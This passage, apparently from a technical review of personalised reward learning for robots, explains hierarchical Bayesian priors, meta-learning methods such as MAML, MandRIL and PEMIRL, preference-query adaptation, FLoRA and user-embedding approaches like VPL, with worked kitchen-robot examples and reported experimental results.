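2. For each demonstrator, draw a reward function and a value of c from that population.
3. Work out how such a demonstrator would behave, and the probability that they would take the actions in the actual demonstration.
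4. Multiply these probabilities over all demonstrators to get a weight for the whole draw.

Each demonstrator's estimated reward is the weighted average of the K rewards drawn for that person. The multiplication in the fourth step links the demonstrators, because a draw gets a high weight only if one population explains them all. It also makes the algorithm slow, because with 20 demonstrators, a draw that fits 19 of them well and one badly gets almost no weight. The researchers therefore also tried a Metropolis-Hastings version.

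Their second prior replaces the formula for P(action), which they considered hard to justify. Instead, the designer states how close to optimal the demonstrator is likely to be. For example, an exponential prior gives a probability of 1 − exp(−cε) that the demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour by less than ε, where c now sets how quickly larger shortfalls become improbable. The algorithm samples K policies, or rules for choosing actions, that could have produced the demonstration. For every policy and every candidate reward, it calculates how far the policy falls short of the best policy for that reward. Rewards under which the sampled policies have small shortfalls become more probable.

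For a finite set of candidate rewards between 0 and 1, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proved that the expected error from using only K samples is at most

(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K)

where γ is the discount factor, which says how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With γ = 0.95 and 10,000 samples, the bound is 0.70, on a scale where the largest possible total reward is 20. The bound covers only sampling error. It doesn't say how many demonstrations are needed.

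They tested the models on two kinds of simulated problem. One was a chain, in which an agent moves along a short row of states. They drew the rewards from a Dirichlet distribution and compared the first model with an imitator, which copies the demonstrated behaviour, for one, two, five and ten tasks. The model's advantage grew with the number of tasks. The total number of demonstrations was fixed at ten, so more tasks meant fewer demonstrations of each, and some of the growth probably came from the imitator having less to copy. In a separate test on a single task with longer demonstrations, the second model consistently outperformed the imitator, while the simple sampler for the first model converged slowly.

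The other kind was a set of randomly generated decision problems. The researchers drew each task's rewards from a shared population and gave the algorithms one 50-step demonstration per task, from a demonstrator who made mistakes. With 20 tasks, their older model already outperformed the demonstrator, and the multitask model did better still. The gap between the two models grew with more tasks, because the multitask model had more evidence about the population, while the older one slowly got worse because it assumed that all demonstrations shared one reward.

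These experiments are early evidence that a shared prior gets more useful as the number of training users grows. However, the older model fits one reward for everybody, so beating it doesn't show how much the prior improves on learning each user's reward separately. The rewards also came from the kind of population that the model assumes, which real users may not resemble.

A designer may not want a single population mean at all if the demonstrators' aims conflict. Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2020), in *Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators*, borrow most from the demonstrators whose rewards look closest to the new one. They keep a posterior over each demonstrator's weights and choose shares a₁, a₂ and so on, adding up to 1, that minimise

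(distance between the new weights and the shared-out average)² + Σ aᵢ² × (uncertainty about demonstrator i)

Suppose a new user's speed weight seems to be about 3.5, halfway between Ana's 5 and Ben's 2. If the robot is equally sure of Ana's and Ben's weights, it gives each demonstrator a half share. If the variance of its estimate is 4 for Ana and 1 for Ben, Ana's share falls to 39%. The robot then trains on each demonstrator's recorded experience in proportion to these shares, and gradually switches to its own experience.

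In a simulated supply chain with one factory and six warehouses, this method did about as well as using the single most suitable source, without being told which one it was. The study had no human users, and the method could judge similarity from the new task's numerical rewards, such as shipping costs. A robot in Ben's kitchen gets no such numbers and would have to rely on his answers.

### Recent tests on real people's choices

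The best recent test of this kind of prior comes from outside robotics. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) fitted hierarchical models to seven survey and travel datasets, each with 284 to 1,204 training users, and then predicted the choices of 100 new users per dataset. The table shows the accuracy before a new user had made any choice.

| What people chose | No population data | Population prior |
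|---|---|---|
| Intercity travel in Switzerland | 25.8% | 68.5% |
| Everyday trips in London | 21.6% | 71.1% |
| New cars in the United States | 33.6% | 64.0% |
| New cars in China | 36.3% | 50.5% |
| Petrol or electric car | 48.5% | 65.8% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 46.1% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 74.1% |

Without population data, the first two figures are below the chance levels of 35% and 25%, because a prior centred on zero favours options with extreme features. The population prior still does much better than chance. Its lead over the method without population data narrowed as users made their own choices, as the formula for n0 predicts. Adding personal details such as age and income made little difference, except for London trips and beer.

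Much of this gain comes from preferences that nearly everybody shares, such as wanting to pay less. The population's covariance matters more once answers arrive. Arcanjo and colleagues also asked a language model for a prior, but learning from new choices was slower with that prior than with the hierarchical one. When they kept the language model's means but used the covariance from real users, learning was faster on six of the seven datasets. The language model's stated uncertainties were far too narrow. On the Swiss data, the researchers had to widen them about 16-fold before learning was as fast as with a prior that had a fixed, broad spread.

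In other data, the personal part of the model adds nothing. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, studied people's choices between chatbots' replies. They modeled each user's weights as the population's weights plus a personal deviation, and penalized the deviation's squared size. This is a form of partial pooling, because a squared penalty has the same effect as a bell-shaped prior. A heavier penalty corresponds to a smaller τ.

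On the Community Alignment dataset, removing every user's personal deviation from the population's weights changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For 60 new users, adapting the weights to five answers made predictions 1.2 points worse than leaving them unchanged. On a second dataset, PRISM, a user's own weights predicted no better than another user's.

The method can find personal differences when they are strong. With artificial users who had opposing tastes, a user's own weights were 40 points more accurate than another user's. Eldagla and colleagues suggest that real differences may be weaker, or that the model's features may not capture them. Either would give a small τ and a very large n0, so five answers should barely move the estimate. A robot designer can run the same check before asking new users anything, by testing whether training users' personal weights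 predict their held-out answers better than the population's weights do.

### Where this form is still the best choice

The hierarchical model suits robots whose behaviour depends on a few features that the designer can name. With two reward weights, the population has two means and three numbers for the spread and correlation. With ten weights, it has ten means and 55 such numbers. A few hundred users can still be enough to estimate these if the hyperprior stabilises the estimates. The chatbot embeddings that Eldagla and colleagues used have 4,096 dimensions, so a full covariance would need more than eight million numbers. They avoided this by building every user's reward from a handful of shared directions, fitted jointly with the users' weights, but the quality of the model then depends on the quality of those directions.

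It is also a sensible first choice when data are scarce. Arcanjo and colleagues found that with 25 surveyed users, the survey's estimate of the population mean was at least as good as the language model's on every dataset. On the Chinese car data, however, priors fitted to fewer than about six people were badly overconfident. The researchers used single best estimates of the population's mean and covariance, so averaging over a hyperprior might have helped.

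The model may still be usable when the population isn't bell-shaped. Andrews, Ansari and Currim (2002), in *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models*, compared it with a model that assumes a few distinct groups and found both quite robust when their assumptions were wrong. Models fitted to each person separately overfitted the data.

The strongest reason to choose this form is that it measures the uncertainty in its estimates. After four answers, the kitchen robot's best estimate of Cleo's distance weight is 4.0, but it has a 50% chance of picking the wrong pass, which is a good reason to ask her another question. After 12 answers, the chance that the wide pass is right is 84%, and the designer can decide whether that is enough. These percentages are only as reliable as the model. If Cleo cares about something that isn't among the features, such as whether the robot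 approaches from behind, the standard deviation will still shrink with every answer, even though the robot keeps getting her wishes wrong.

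## Meta-learning a reward function that adapts in a few steps

A robot that judges behaviour from camera images usually has a neural network as its reward function, with thousands of weights, none of which represents speed or distance alone. A full hierarchical model of that many weights is impractical. Meta-learning replaces the explicit population distribution with one set of starting weights that a few small corrections can turn into a good reward function for each user.

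Meta-learning trains the starting weights to predict each person's answers well after the robot has adjusted them to that person, whereas ordinary training optimizes the weights to predict everybody's answers well on average. The meta-learned weights may predict nobody's answers well before the robot adjusts them.

### The MAML update

The best-known algorithm of this kind is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, designed for any model that learns by gradient descent. In gradient descent, a computer measures the model's prediction error, called the loss, and repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces it fastest. Finn and colleagues wrote the algorithm for tasks, but it works the same way if each "task" is a user. It starts with random weights θ and repeats these steps:

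1. Pick a batch of training users at random.
2. For each user i, take a few answers and calculate the gradient of the loss, ∇Lᵢ(θ).
3. Make the inner step, θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ), where α is the step size. This gives a separate set of adapted weights for each user.
4. Take other answers from the same user and measure the loss of the adapted weights on them.
5. Make the outer step, θ ← θ − β∇ΣLᵢ(θᵢ′), which moves the shared starting point so that the losses from step 4 would have been smaller.

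Step 4 uses held-out answers because a large network can easily memorise a handful of examples. A starting point scores well only if the adapted weights predict answers from the same person that were not used to adapt them. When a new user arrives, the robot needs only steps 2 and 3.

The inner step is easy to do by hand with one weight. Take the earlier query in which Cleo chooses between two passes, one of them 1 m further away and 0.5 m/s slower. Her speed weight is 6, so she picks the more distant pass with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w − 3))), where w is her distance weight. The loss for that answer is −log p, and its slope is −(1 − p). If the starting point is w = 3, then p = 0.5 and each such answer contributes a slope of −0.5. Suppose Cleo picks the more distant pass four times out of four. With α = 0.5,

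w′ = 3 − 0.5 × (4 × −0.5) = 4

The Bayesian calculation for the same four answers had its peak at 4.04. The close match depends on the choice of α.

For the outer step, suppose Cleo's held-out answer is again the more distant pass. At w′ = 4, the model gives that answer a probability of 0.73, so the slope with respect to w′ is −0.27. But the designer needs the slope with respect to the starting point. Raising the starting point by 0.1 raises the adapted weight by only 0.05, because p is then higher and the inner step shorter. The slope with respect to the starting point is therefore −0.13, and with β = 0.1, Cleo's answer moves the starting point from 3 to 3.013.

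The factor of one half comes from a second derivative, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. When Finn and colleagues left it out, accuracy on an image-recognition test with one example per category fell only from 48.7% to 48.1%, and with five examples it hardly changed. The network computations ran about a third faster.

### Why the best start isn't the average

A small example shows how the two kinds of training differ. Ana's distance weight is 2 and Ben's is 4. Each answer is a direct reading of the weight, as in the simpler version of the hierarchical model, but without noise. Ana gives eight answers for the inner step and another eight that are held out, while Ben gives two of each. With α = 0.4, one inner step moves the starting weight 80% of the way to Ana's weight and 20% of the way to Ben's.

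| What training optimises | Starting point | Ana's error after one step | Ben's error after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 2.4 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| Accuracy after one step | 3.6 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Ordinary training puts the starting point near Ana, who supplied most of the data. Meta-learning puts it near Ben, because his two answers are too few to correct a bad start, whereas Ana's eight are enough. Meta-learning does not protect unusual users in general. If Ana and Ben gave equally many answers, both methods would start at 3, and if there were nine users like Ana for every one like Ben, both would start near Ana.

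With a neural network, the difference can be much larger. Finn and colleagues trained networks to fit sine waves that varied in height and phase. A network trained on all the waves together had learned from contradictory examples and couldn't fit a new wave from five points, but the MAML network could. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, the MAML network predicted the other half correctly, because it had learned the shape the waves share. A reward network could learn shared structure in the same way, for example that people who dislike a fast robot near the stove also dislike one near the sink.

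### MandRIL: meta-learning from demonstrations

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied MAML to reward functions. Their algorithm, MandRIL, learns from demonstrations under the maximum entropy model. The loss is the negative log probability of the demonstrated paths. Its gradient with respect to the reward for being in a particular place is

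(how often an agent with the current reward would go there) − (how often the demonstrator went there)

In the kitchen, the model predicted that someone with Ana's weights would steer the robot through the quick pass 47% of the time, the middle pass 32% and the wide pass 21%. If she demonstrates the quick pass, the differences between prediction and demonstration are −0.53, 0.32 and 0.21. A gradient step therefore changes the network's weights to raise the reward of the quick pass and lower the rewards of the other two.

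The first term is the expensive one. Three passes are easy to compare, but in the first MandRIL experiment the agent moved across a grid of 400 squares, in eight directions, for up to 15 moves. That allows about 35 trillion sequences of moves. The computer has to solve a planning problem instead. It finds the best behaviour for the current reward by dynamic programming, which works out the value of each square from its neighbours, and then calculates how often that behaviour visits each square. Every change to the reward changes the best behaviour, so the planning has to happen inside the training loop:

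1. For one task, plan with the starting reward, compare the expected visits with a few demonstrations, and make the inner step.
2. Plan again with the adapted reward, and compare the expected visits with held-out demonstrations.
3. Work back through the inner step to find how the second comparison depends on the starting weights. This requires the derivative of the planning solution, meaning how the expected visits would shift if the reward changed slightly.
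4. Add up the results over a batch of tasks and move the starting point.

The method therefore needs a manageable number of states and known rules for moving between them, as in a grid. A robot arm with seven joints meets neither requirement.

Xu and colleagues built their first test, SpriteWorld, from the graphics of the computer game StarCraft. The reward network took as input an aerial image containing one goal object and two obstacles. The demonstrator received a penalty of 8 for hitting an obstacle, 2 for crossing a square of grass and 1 for a square of dirt. After training on 1,000 such environments, the network was given demonstrations of a new task in one layout. The researchers then rearranged the objects, so that a network that had only memorised the demonstrated path would fail, and measured how much value an agent lost by following the learned reward instead of the true one.

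The experiments compared MandRIL with five alternatives. One learned each reward from scratch. Two were pretrained in the ordinary way, one on all the tasks and the other on a single task, and then fine-tuned on the new task. The last two adapted without a gradient step. One was a network that took the demonstrations as an extra input image, and the other was a recurrent network that processed them move by move.

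With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL lost much less value than any of the alternatives, which fitted the demonstrated layout well but failed in the new one. With 20 or more demonstrations, only learning from scratch caught up. Ordinary training on all the tasks beforehand gave worse results than learning from scratch, while training on one task beforehand made little difference. MandRIL also kept its lead on unseen objects.

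The second test used simulated houses, seen from the robot's viewpoint. In some tasks the robot had to go to an object or room, and in others it had to pick up an object and carry it somewhere. The researchers trained on 1,004 tasks and tested on 236 new ones in the same houses and 173 in new houses, with five demonstrations of each. The table gives the percentage of successes.

| Method | Carrying, same houses | Going, same houses | Carrying, new houses | Going, new houses |
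|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrator's actions | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| Ordinary training on all tasks, then adjusting | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| Learning from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |
| MandRIL before adapting | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |

MandRIL's advantage is largest on the harder carrying tasks and almost disappears on the easy ones. Learning from scratch is a strong competitor here, partly because it still sees every view in the house, about 2,258 images on average. (The paper also gives combined success rates, but MandRIL's are a few points higher than these columns imply, given the mix of tasks that reproduces the other methods' totals.)

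The bottom row shows that the starting point is of little use without adaptation. Some of this is unavoidable, since without a demonstration the robot can't know which object to carry. But the training objective also doesn't measure how good the reward is before adaptation. A hierarchical prior is often most useful before a new user has answered anything, but a designer shouldn't expect the same of a meta-learned starting point.

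Both tests varied only the task. The demonstrators were programs, and in SpriteWorld they all had the same preference for avoiding grass. The results are good evidence that a meta-learned reward can reduce the number of demonstrations needed for a new task, but the tests didn't directly measure how quickly it would adapt to a new person.

### In what sense a starting point is a prior

A few small gradient steps move the weights only a short distance, so the adapted reward stays near its starting point, much as a Bayesian estimate stays near the population mean. In the one-weight example with direct readings, the two estimates can be identical, and taking fewer steps has the same effect as using a stronger prior. With four answers and α = 0.5, each step covers half the remaining distance to the average of the user's answers. After one step, the starting value still has a 50% share in the estimate,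 as it would with a prior strength n0 of 4. Its share falls to 25% after two steps (n0 = 1.3) and to 3% after five (n0 = 0.1).

Xu and colleagues draw on earlier work showing that this equivalence is exact for a linear model with a quadratic loss. The implied prior is a bell curve centred on the starting weights, and its spread depends on the step size, the number of steps and the curvature of the loss. They call the equivalence a coarse approximation for a deep network.

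Even in the simple case, the implied prior strength changes as answers accumulate, whereas Bayes' rule keeps n0 fixed. If the designer averages the loss over the answers, one step covers half the distance to the user's own average whether the user has given four answers or 40, so the starting point always keeps a 50% weight. If the designer sums the losses instead, one step with 12 answers overshoots the user's average by half the original distance. The number or size of the steps therefore has to change with the amount of data. In SpriteWorld, the researchers trained with one or three inner steps but got better results by taking up to 20 on a new task.

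More seriously, the method gives no measure of uncertainty. From four direct readings averaging 5, the hierarchical model estimated Cleo's distance weight at 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.71. One gradient step gives the same estimate but no standard deviation. The robot therefore can't determine whether it should ask another question, or whether Cleo is so unusual that the starting point is unreliable for her. Xu and colleagues suggest fully Bayesian versions as future work.

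### Inferring a context variable

A robot can also adapt without gradient steps. One network summarises the demonstration in a few numbers, called a context variable, which a shared reward network takes as an extra input. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) presents a version called PEMIRL.

The method trains three networks together. The inference network turns a demonstration into a probability distribution over the context variable m. The reward network scores actions given m, and the policy network chooses actions given m. The reward network learns to score the demonstrator's actions above the policy's, while the policy network learns to choose actions that score higher. The method runs the policy in a simulator, whereas MandRIL solves a planning problem. It therefore doesn't need a list of states or the rules for how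 actions change them, and it can handle continuous movement.

So far, the reward network could still learn one average reward that doesn't depend on m. The researchers therefore add a term for the mutual information between m and behaviour, which is high when the inference network can recover m from the behaviour of an agent that follows the reward. Without this term, the method scored −39 in a maze test, worse than the roughly −29 scored by policies that simply imitated the demonstration.

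The training demonstrations don't need task labels, because a whole demonstration usually contains enough information to identify its goal. In contrast, anonymous answers to preference queries can't show how users differ.

PEMIRL did about as well as imitation when test conditions matched the demonstration, and better when they changed. When Yu and colleagues moved the maze's barrier after the demonstration, the imitation policies kept heading for the old gap. A new policy trained on PEMIRL's inferred reward scored −9, against −5 for an expert. When the researchers disabled two legs of a four-legged robot, a policy trained on the inferred reward scored 153, while every alternative scored below zero and an expert scored 331. One demonstration was enough to infer the reward, but the new maze policy then needed 5.4 million steps of training in simulation.

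The training tasks differed in goal position and direction, not in user. Three of the four domains had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks. The four-legged robot had only two tasks, forward and backward, so it was tested on recognising a familiar goal with a damaged body.

In *SMILe*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel (2019) trained a similar system that can use several demonstrations at once. It also works when the demonstrations record only states and not actions, as when a robot watches a person on video. In one experiment, a simulated running robot had to match the speed in a demonstration. With four demonstrations of each training speed, SMILe missed the target speed by 0.18 on average, on a scale that went up to about 3. A network trained to copy actions missed by 0.93, and by 0.47 when trained on 64 demonstrations of each speed. Other experiments varied the goal position, the robot's physical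 properties and a rule for sorting pairs of points.

Users can differ in the speed they prefer, so this experiment comes closer than the others to adapting to people, although the demonstrators were again programs. The training speeds were 0.1 apart and the test speeds lay halfway between them, so every "new user" was within 0.05 of a familiar one. The result shows that the method can interpolate between nearby speeds, but not how it would handle a user who wants a speed outside the training range.

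The evidence on whether to use gradient steps or a context variable is mixed. In SpriteWorld, both networks that took demonstrations as input overfitted, but PEMIRL and SMILe, which also take demonstrations as input, worked well. Those two learned from compact descriptions of the robot's state instead of images, which may explain the difference. Ghasemipour and colleagues point out that MandRIL would need significant changes to work for continuous control. Later work such as *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds on the context-based approach, and so do encoders that infer a vector for each user from answers.

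### Adapting from answers

With preference queries, the new user doesn't have to demonstrate anything. Hejna and Sadigh used the MAML update with queries instead of demonstrations, though *PEARL* (2023) objects that their method needs millions of labels collected in advance. Another approach learns a set of possible goals during training and uses the new user's answers to pick one.

Ren and colleagues use a policy that takes a task vector as an extra input, and a second network that predicts which of two behaviours someone with a given vector would prefer. For a new task, their algorithm draws a pool of candidate vectors and counts how often each one's predictions differ from the user's answers. After the last query, it keeps the candidate with the fewest mismatches. If every answer were reliable, the robot could discard each candidate at its first mismatch and roughly halve the pool with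 each well-chosen query, but an unreliable answer might make it discard the right one.

The researchers solved this with a tool from the theory of guessing games in which some answers are lies. The designer sets a total number of queries and a maximum number of errors. Each candidate's weight is the number of ways the remaining answers could turn out without its mismatches exceeding that maximum. Suppose the limits are ten queries and two errors, and six queries remain. A candidate with no mismatches can still have zero, one or two, so its weight is 1 + 6 + 15 = 22. With one mismatch the weight is 1 + 6 = 7, with two it is 1, and with three it is 0. The robot asks the query that splits the total weight most evenly between the two possible answers.

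In simulation, a program answered ten queries per task and gave the wrong answer 20% of the time. The method outperformed a simple halving search and random queries. When there were no errors, the halving search did just as well, so the method's advantage comes from tolerating wrong answers. Errors still reduced its performance somewhat, which isn't surprising, because at that error rate about a third of ten-answer sessions contain more than two wrong answers.

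In a small test with people, only 6.2% of the answers were wrong. But the researchers told the participants which direction the robot should go, so the test measured whether people can judge videos against a given goal, not how well the robot learns someone's own wishes. The training distribution varied only the target direction, speed or location. Some of the tasks had just two possibilities, forward and backward, which a single reliable answer would settle. Ten answers may be far too few for a user whose reward depends on many features.

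*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Adaptation from Human Feedback via Preference-Order-Preserving Task Embedding* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) presents POEM, a method that arranges task vectors so that the distances between them predict preferences. If a user's vector is closer to vector A than to vector B, the user should prefer the behaviour that is best for A to the one that is best for B. During training, POEM applies the Bradley-Terry formula to similarities between vectors instead of rewards, and the encoder learns to match the true preferences.

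The robot looks for pairs of behaviours that will eliminate as many candidate weights as possible, whichever one the user picks. Suppose the only unknown is a speed weight between 1 and 5, and the robot shows the best behaviours for weights of 2 and 4. If the user picks the second, the robot drops every candidate below the midpoint, 3.

Xu and Zhu proved that with error-free answers, the remaining candidates converge on the right vector. With errors, their guarantee levels off because one term in the bound halves with every query but another depends only on the error rate. The proof also assumes that the new task comes from the training distribution and that the encoder has arranged the vectors perfectly. In simulations with up to ten queries, POEM outperformed the methods they compared it with. The tasks differed in a running robot's speed or direction, or in the job a robot arm had to do.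 Again, the training distribution didn't include users who wanted the same job done in different ways.

### Changing the style without forgetting the task

Adjusting a whole reward network to a few answers can damage what it has already learned. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025), in *FLoRA*, showed this with a simulated arm that could close a drawer. They used ordinary fine-tuning to adapt the reward network to 200 artificial answers from a user who wanted the arm to approach from the right. The network then gave high rewards only in a narrow region on that side, and the arm could end up pushing the table instead of the drawer. They call this catastrophic reward forgetting.

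FLoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction. For each layer with a weight matrix W, the adapted layer uses

W + BA

where B has only a few columns and A has equally few rows. This makes BA a low-rank matrix, one that can change the layer's output in only a few independent directions. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 weights. With the rank of 16 that the researchers used, B and A together have 8,192. B starts at zero, so before the first answer the robot behaves exactly as it did originally.

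After 200 answers on a button-pressing task, FLoRA scored 1,044 on the original job and fine-tuning scored 210. FLoRA also matched the requested style better. After 200 answers on the drawer task, FLoRA did the job better (3,576 against 2,971), but fine-tuning was closer to the requested style. With 400 answers, FLoRA was better on both measures.

Marta and colleagues also tested a real four-legged robot that follows a person, where the new style was to stay on one side. The robot completed 65% of 20 runs with FLoRA and 10% with fine-tuning. With a third method, which creates extra training data from the answers, it completed 75% but nearly collided with the person in 40% of runs, compared with 10% for FLoRA. A real robot arm pushed a drawer further and more slowly with FLoRA than with either alternative, though no method closed the drawer completely.

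FLoRA's training did not vary users or tasks. The original reward covers one task, and each experiment adds one scripted style. The frozen network is a strong prior about how to do the task, but it contains no information about how people differ, so every new user has to teach the correction from scratch. This took between 20 and 400 answers in simulation. A designer with many training users could learn the directions of the correction from them, so that a new user's answers would only have to determine how far to move along each direction.

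## Representing each user by a short learned vector

A few numbers can describe a user if people's wishes differ in only a few ways. Ana's reward weights are 5 for speed and 2 for distance, and Ben's are 2 and 4. Both fit the formula

(speed weight, distance weight) = (3.5, 3) + z × (−1.5, 1)

where z is −1 for Ana and 1 for Ben. Someone halfway between them has z = 0. If other users lie close to the same line, a robot that has learned the line from training users has to find only z for each new user.

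That saves one unknown out of two, but the saving grows with the size of the reward function. Suppose people who want the robot to keep its distance usually also want it to turn slowly, run quietly and warn them before it moves. One number can then set all four weights. A neural network can take z as an extra input, so that everyone shares the same network weights and only z differs between people. In the robot experiments below, the reward network had more than 65,000 weights, while z, called a user embedding, was a list of 8, 16 or 32 numbers.

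The hierarchical model can represent the same pattern as a strong correlation between reward weights, but somebody has to name the features first. With a user embedding, training finds the directions in which users differ. However, some people may not fit the embedding. If somebody wants both speed and distance, with weights of 5 and 4, no value of z produces those weights, so some error will remain however many questions that person answers.

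### Variational Preference Learning

PEMIRL and POEM also describe the goal with a short vector, but their training data varied the task. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, kept the task the same and varied what scripted users wanted. Their method, VPL, trains two networks together. The encoder turns a user's answers into an embedding, and the reward network scores behaviour for a user with that embedding. Training repeats these steps:

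1. Take a few answers from one training user. The robot experiments used between 2 and 16.
2. Feed them to the encoder, which returns a bell curve over z, with a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the vector.
3. Draw a value of z from that curve and give it to the reward network together with each option in a query.
4. Predict the user's answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, where the rewards now depend on z:

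P(user prefers A to B | z) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A, z) − R(B, z)))]

5. Adjust both networks to increase the objective.

The designer doesn't have to sort the users or describe them, only to record which answers came from the same person.

The objective has two terms:

average log P(answer | z) − β × KL(user's curve, population's curve)

The first term of the training objective favours accurate predictions. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one user's probability distribution over z departs from the whole population's. The penalty keeps users close together, so that neighbouring values of z have similar rewards. Without it, the encoder could place the training users far apart, and a new user's embedding might fall in a gap where the reward network had not been trained.

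If the population's curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the divergence for a vector with one number is

½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

Suppose the encoder describes Ben with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. The divergence penalty is ½ × (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) = 0.82. Ben picks the wide pass 83% of the time. A model given z = 1 predicts this rate, while a model of the average user predicts 60%, so using z raises the log probability of each of his answers by 0.13 on average. With β = 1 and the gains added up over his answers, seven such answers would make up for the penalty. Poddar and colleagues varied β between 0 and 1 during training. They also let the population's mean and spread change instead of fixing them at 0 and 1, which made the robot experiments more stable.

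Adapting to a new user requires no further training. The robot feeds the user's answers to the encoder, which immediately outputs an embedding and a standard deviation that measures the embedding's uncertainty.

### From an embedding to a policy

The robot also needs a policy, and training a new one for each user would be slow. Poddar and colleagues trained a single policy that takes z as an input. They started with recorded robot movements that had no rewards. They drew many values of z from the population's curve and used the reward network to score the movements under each value. A standard algorithm for learning from recorded data then found good actions for every z. For a new user, the policy needs only that user's embedding as input.

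If a user always picks the quick pass, a reward gap of 5 fits the answers about as well as a gap of 50. In the first version of this method, the reward network therefore learned rewards on very different scales for different values of z, and the users with the largest rewards could dominate the policy's training.

The researchers solved this by replacing each option's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other options in the data. In practice, they compared it with 1,000 of them. For the three passes in the kitchen, the gap between Ana's original rewards for the quick pass and the wide pass is 0.8, and it would be 8 if all her weights were ten times larger. With the new rewards, the same change widens the gap only from 0.19 to 0.65, and the gap can never exceed 1. In a maze test, this method worked better than dividing each user's rewards by their average,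 which did very badly, or dividing all rewards by the largest one, which worked fairly well.

### The simulated robots

On four simulated tasks, Poddar and colleagues compared VPL with an ordinary single reward function and with distributional preference learning, which estimates how much rewards vary across users but can't identify which user has which reward. The table summarises the results.

| Task | How the scripted users differed | Without user embeddings | With VPL |
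|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | Two possible goals | Went to a wrong goal | Nearly as good as a policy that was told the goal |
| The same maze | Ten possible goals | Served one kind of user | Reached users' goals more often |
| Placing a box with a robot arm | Two possible places | Chose a place at random | Chose the right place |
| Putting away a bowl | Five users, each with a ranking of five places | Failed to find the right place | Mostly found the right place |
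| The same bowl | 100 users with different rankings | Much less successful | Much more successful |
| Tidying a kitchen | Sorting by function or by material | Used one rule for everyone | Followed each user's rule, given enough answers |

In the bowl task, most of the five users ranked the desk first. The single reward function learned to favour the desk and did not reflect the preferences of users who wanted the bowl somewhere else, while VPL recovered all five users' rewards. In the two-goal maze, where users were evenly split, the single reward was a blend that suited neither group.

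In the tidying task, VPL's accuracy depended on how many questions the robot asked. All users agreed on where some objects belonged, so questions about those objects revealed nothing about the individual user. A longer list of random questions was more likely to include a useful one.

A robot can also choose its questions. The researchers drew many candidate sets of questions, computed the encoder's output for every possible combination of answers, and kept the set whose answers would be most informative about z. With these questions, the robot performed as well as it did with twice as many random ones. In an appendix to the paper, about two chosen questions matched about eight random ones. The robot can do this calculation once, after training, and then ask every new user the same questions. The drawback is that later questions can't depend on earlier answers.

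These experiments are good evidence that a robot can learn conflicting preferences from mixed data and tell users apart from a few answers. They are weaker evidence about new people because, as Barreto and colleagues point out, the tests covered only users whose preferences were already in the training data. Most of the tasks also had only two or five kinds of user, so a designer could have sorted them into types instead. The 100 users in the bowl task are less varied than they sound, because the robot uses only each user's top-ranked place, and there are only five places. All the users and robots were simulated.

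### Shared features with personal coefficients

In VPL, the embedding can affect the reward in complicated ways. Barreto and colleagues use a simpler design, the reward-feature model, in which the reward is a weighted sum:

R(behaviour) = w₁ × φ₁(behaviour) + w₂ × φ₂(behaviour) + …

This looks like the kitchen robot's reward function, except that a neural network learns the features φ from the training users' answers. Training adjusts the features and every training user's coefficients w together. Adapting to a new user keeps the features fixed and fits only that user's coefficients, which serve as the user embedding. This fit is logistic regression, a standard calculation that can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Two other research groups proposed the same design at about the same time, under the names LoRe and PReF.

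The tests used language models, with the scripted users described earlier. The model learned 32 features from 60 training users, without access to the 13 features that the scripted users liked or disliked. It then adapted to the 500 new users. The table shows how often it predicted new users' choices correctly.

| Answers from the new user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
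| Accuracy | 55% | 57% | 59% | 71% | 77% | 78% | 79% |

With five answers or fewer, the model is only a little better than a coin toss. One reason is that many combinations of 13 tastes can explain five answers. Another is that the model shares features between users but has no prior over the coefficients, so it treats common combinations of tastes as no more likely than rare ones. A designer could add a prior by fitting a hierarchical model to the training users' coefficients.

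Barreto and colleagues also tested features from a network that had learned one reward for all the training users. Fitting new coefficients to ten answers did not improve this model. The features that best predict the average answer apparently don't capture how people differ, which is another reason to record who gave each answer. A larger network on top of frozen features also did poorly, probably because ten answers were too few to determine so many weights.

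The simple design doesn't seem to lose accuracy. On a test modelled on one of Poddar and colleagues' own, with users seen in training, the reward-feature model was right 61.6% of the time and VPL 61.5%. To test the model on new users from a different population, the researchers changed how often training users liked each feature but kept the new users the same. The reward-feature model's accuracy fell, but much less than that of a single reward.

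A weighted sum could also help a robot adapt quickly. Some reinforcement learning methods can prepare in advance for any set of coefficients, so the robot could change its behaviour as soon as it had fitted the new user's coefficients. Barreto and colleagues suggest combining these methods with a weighted sum but didn't test this on a robot.

### When the encoder stops telling users apart

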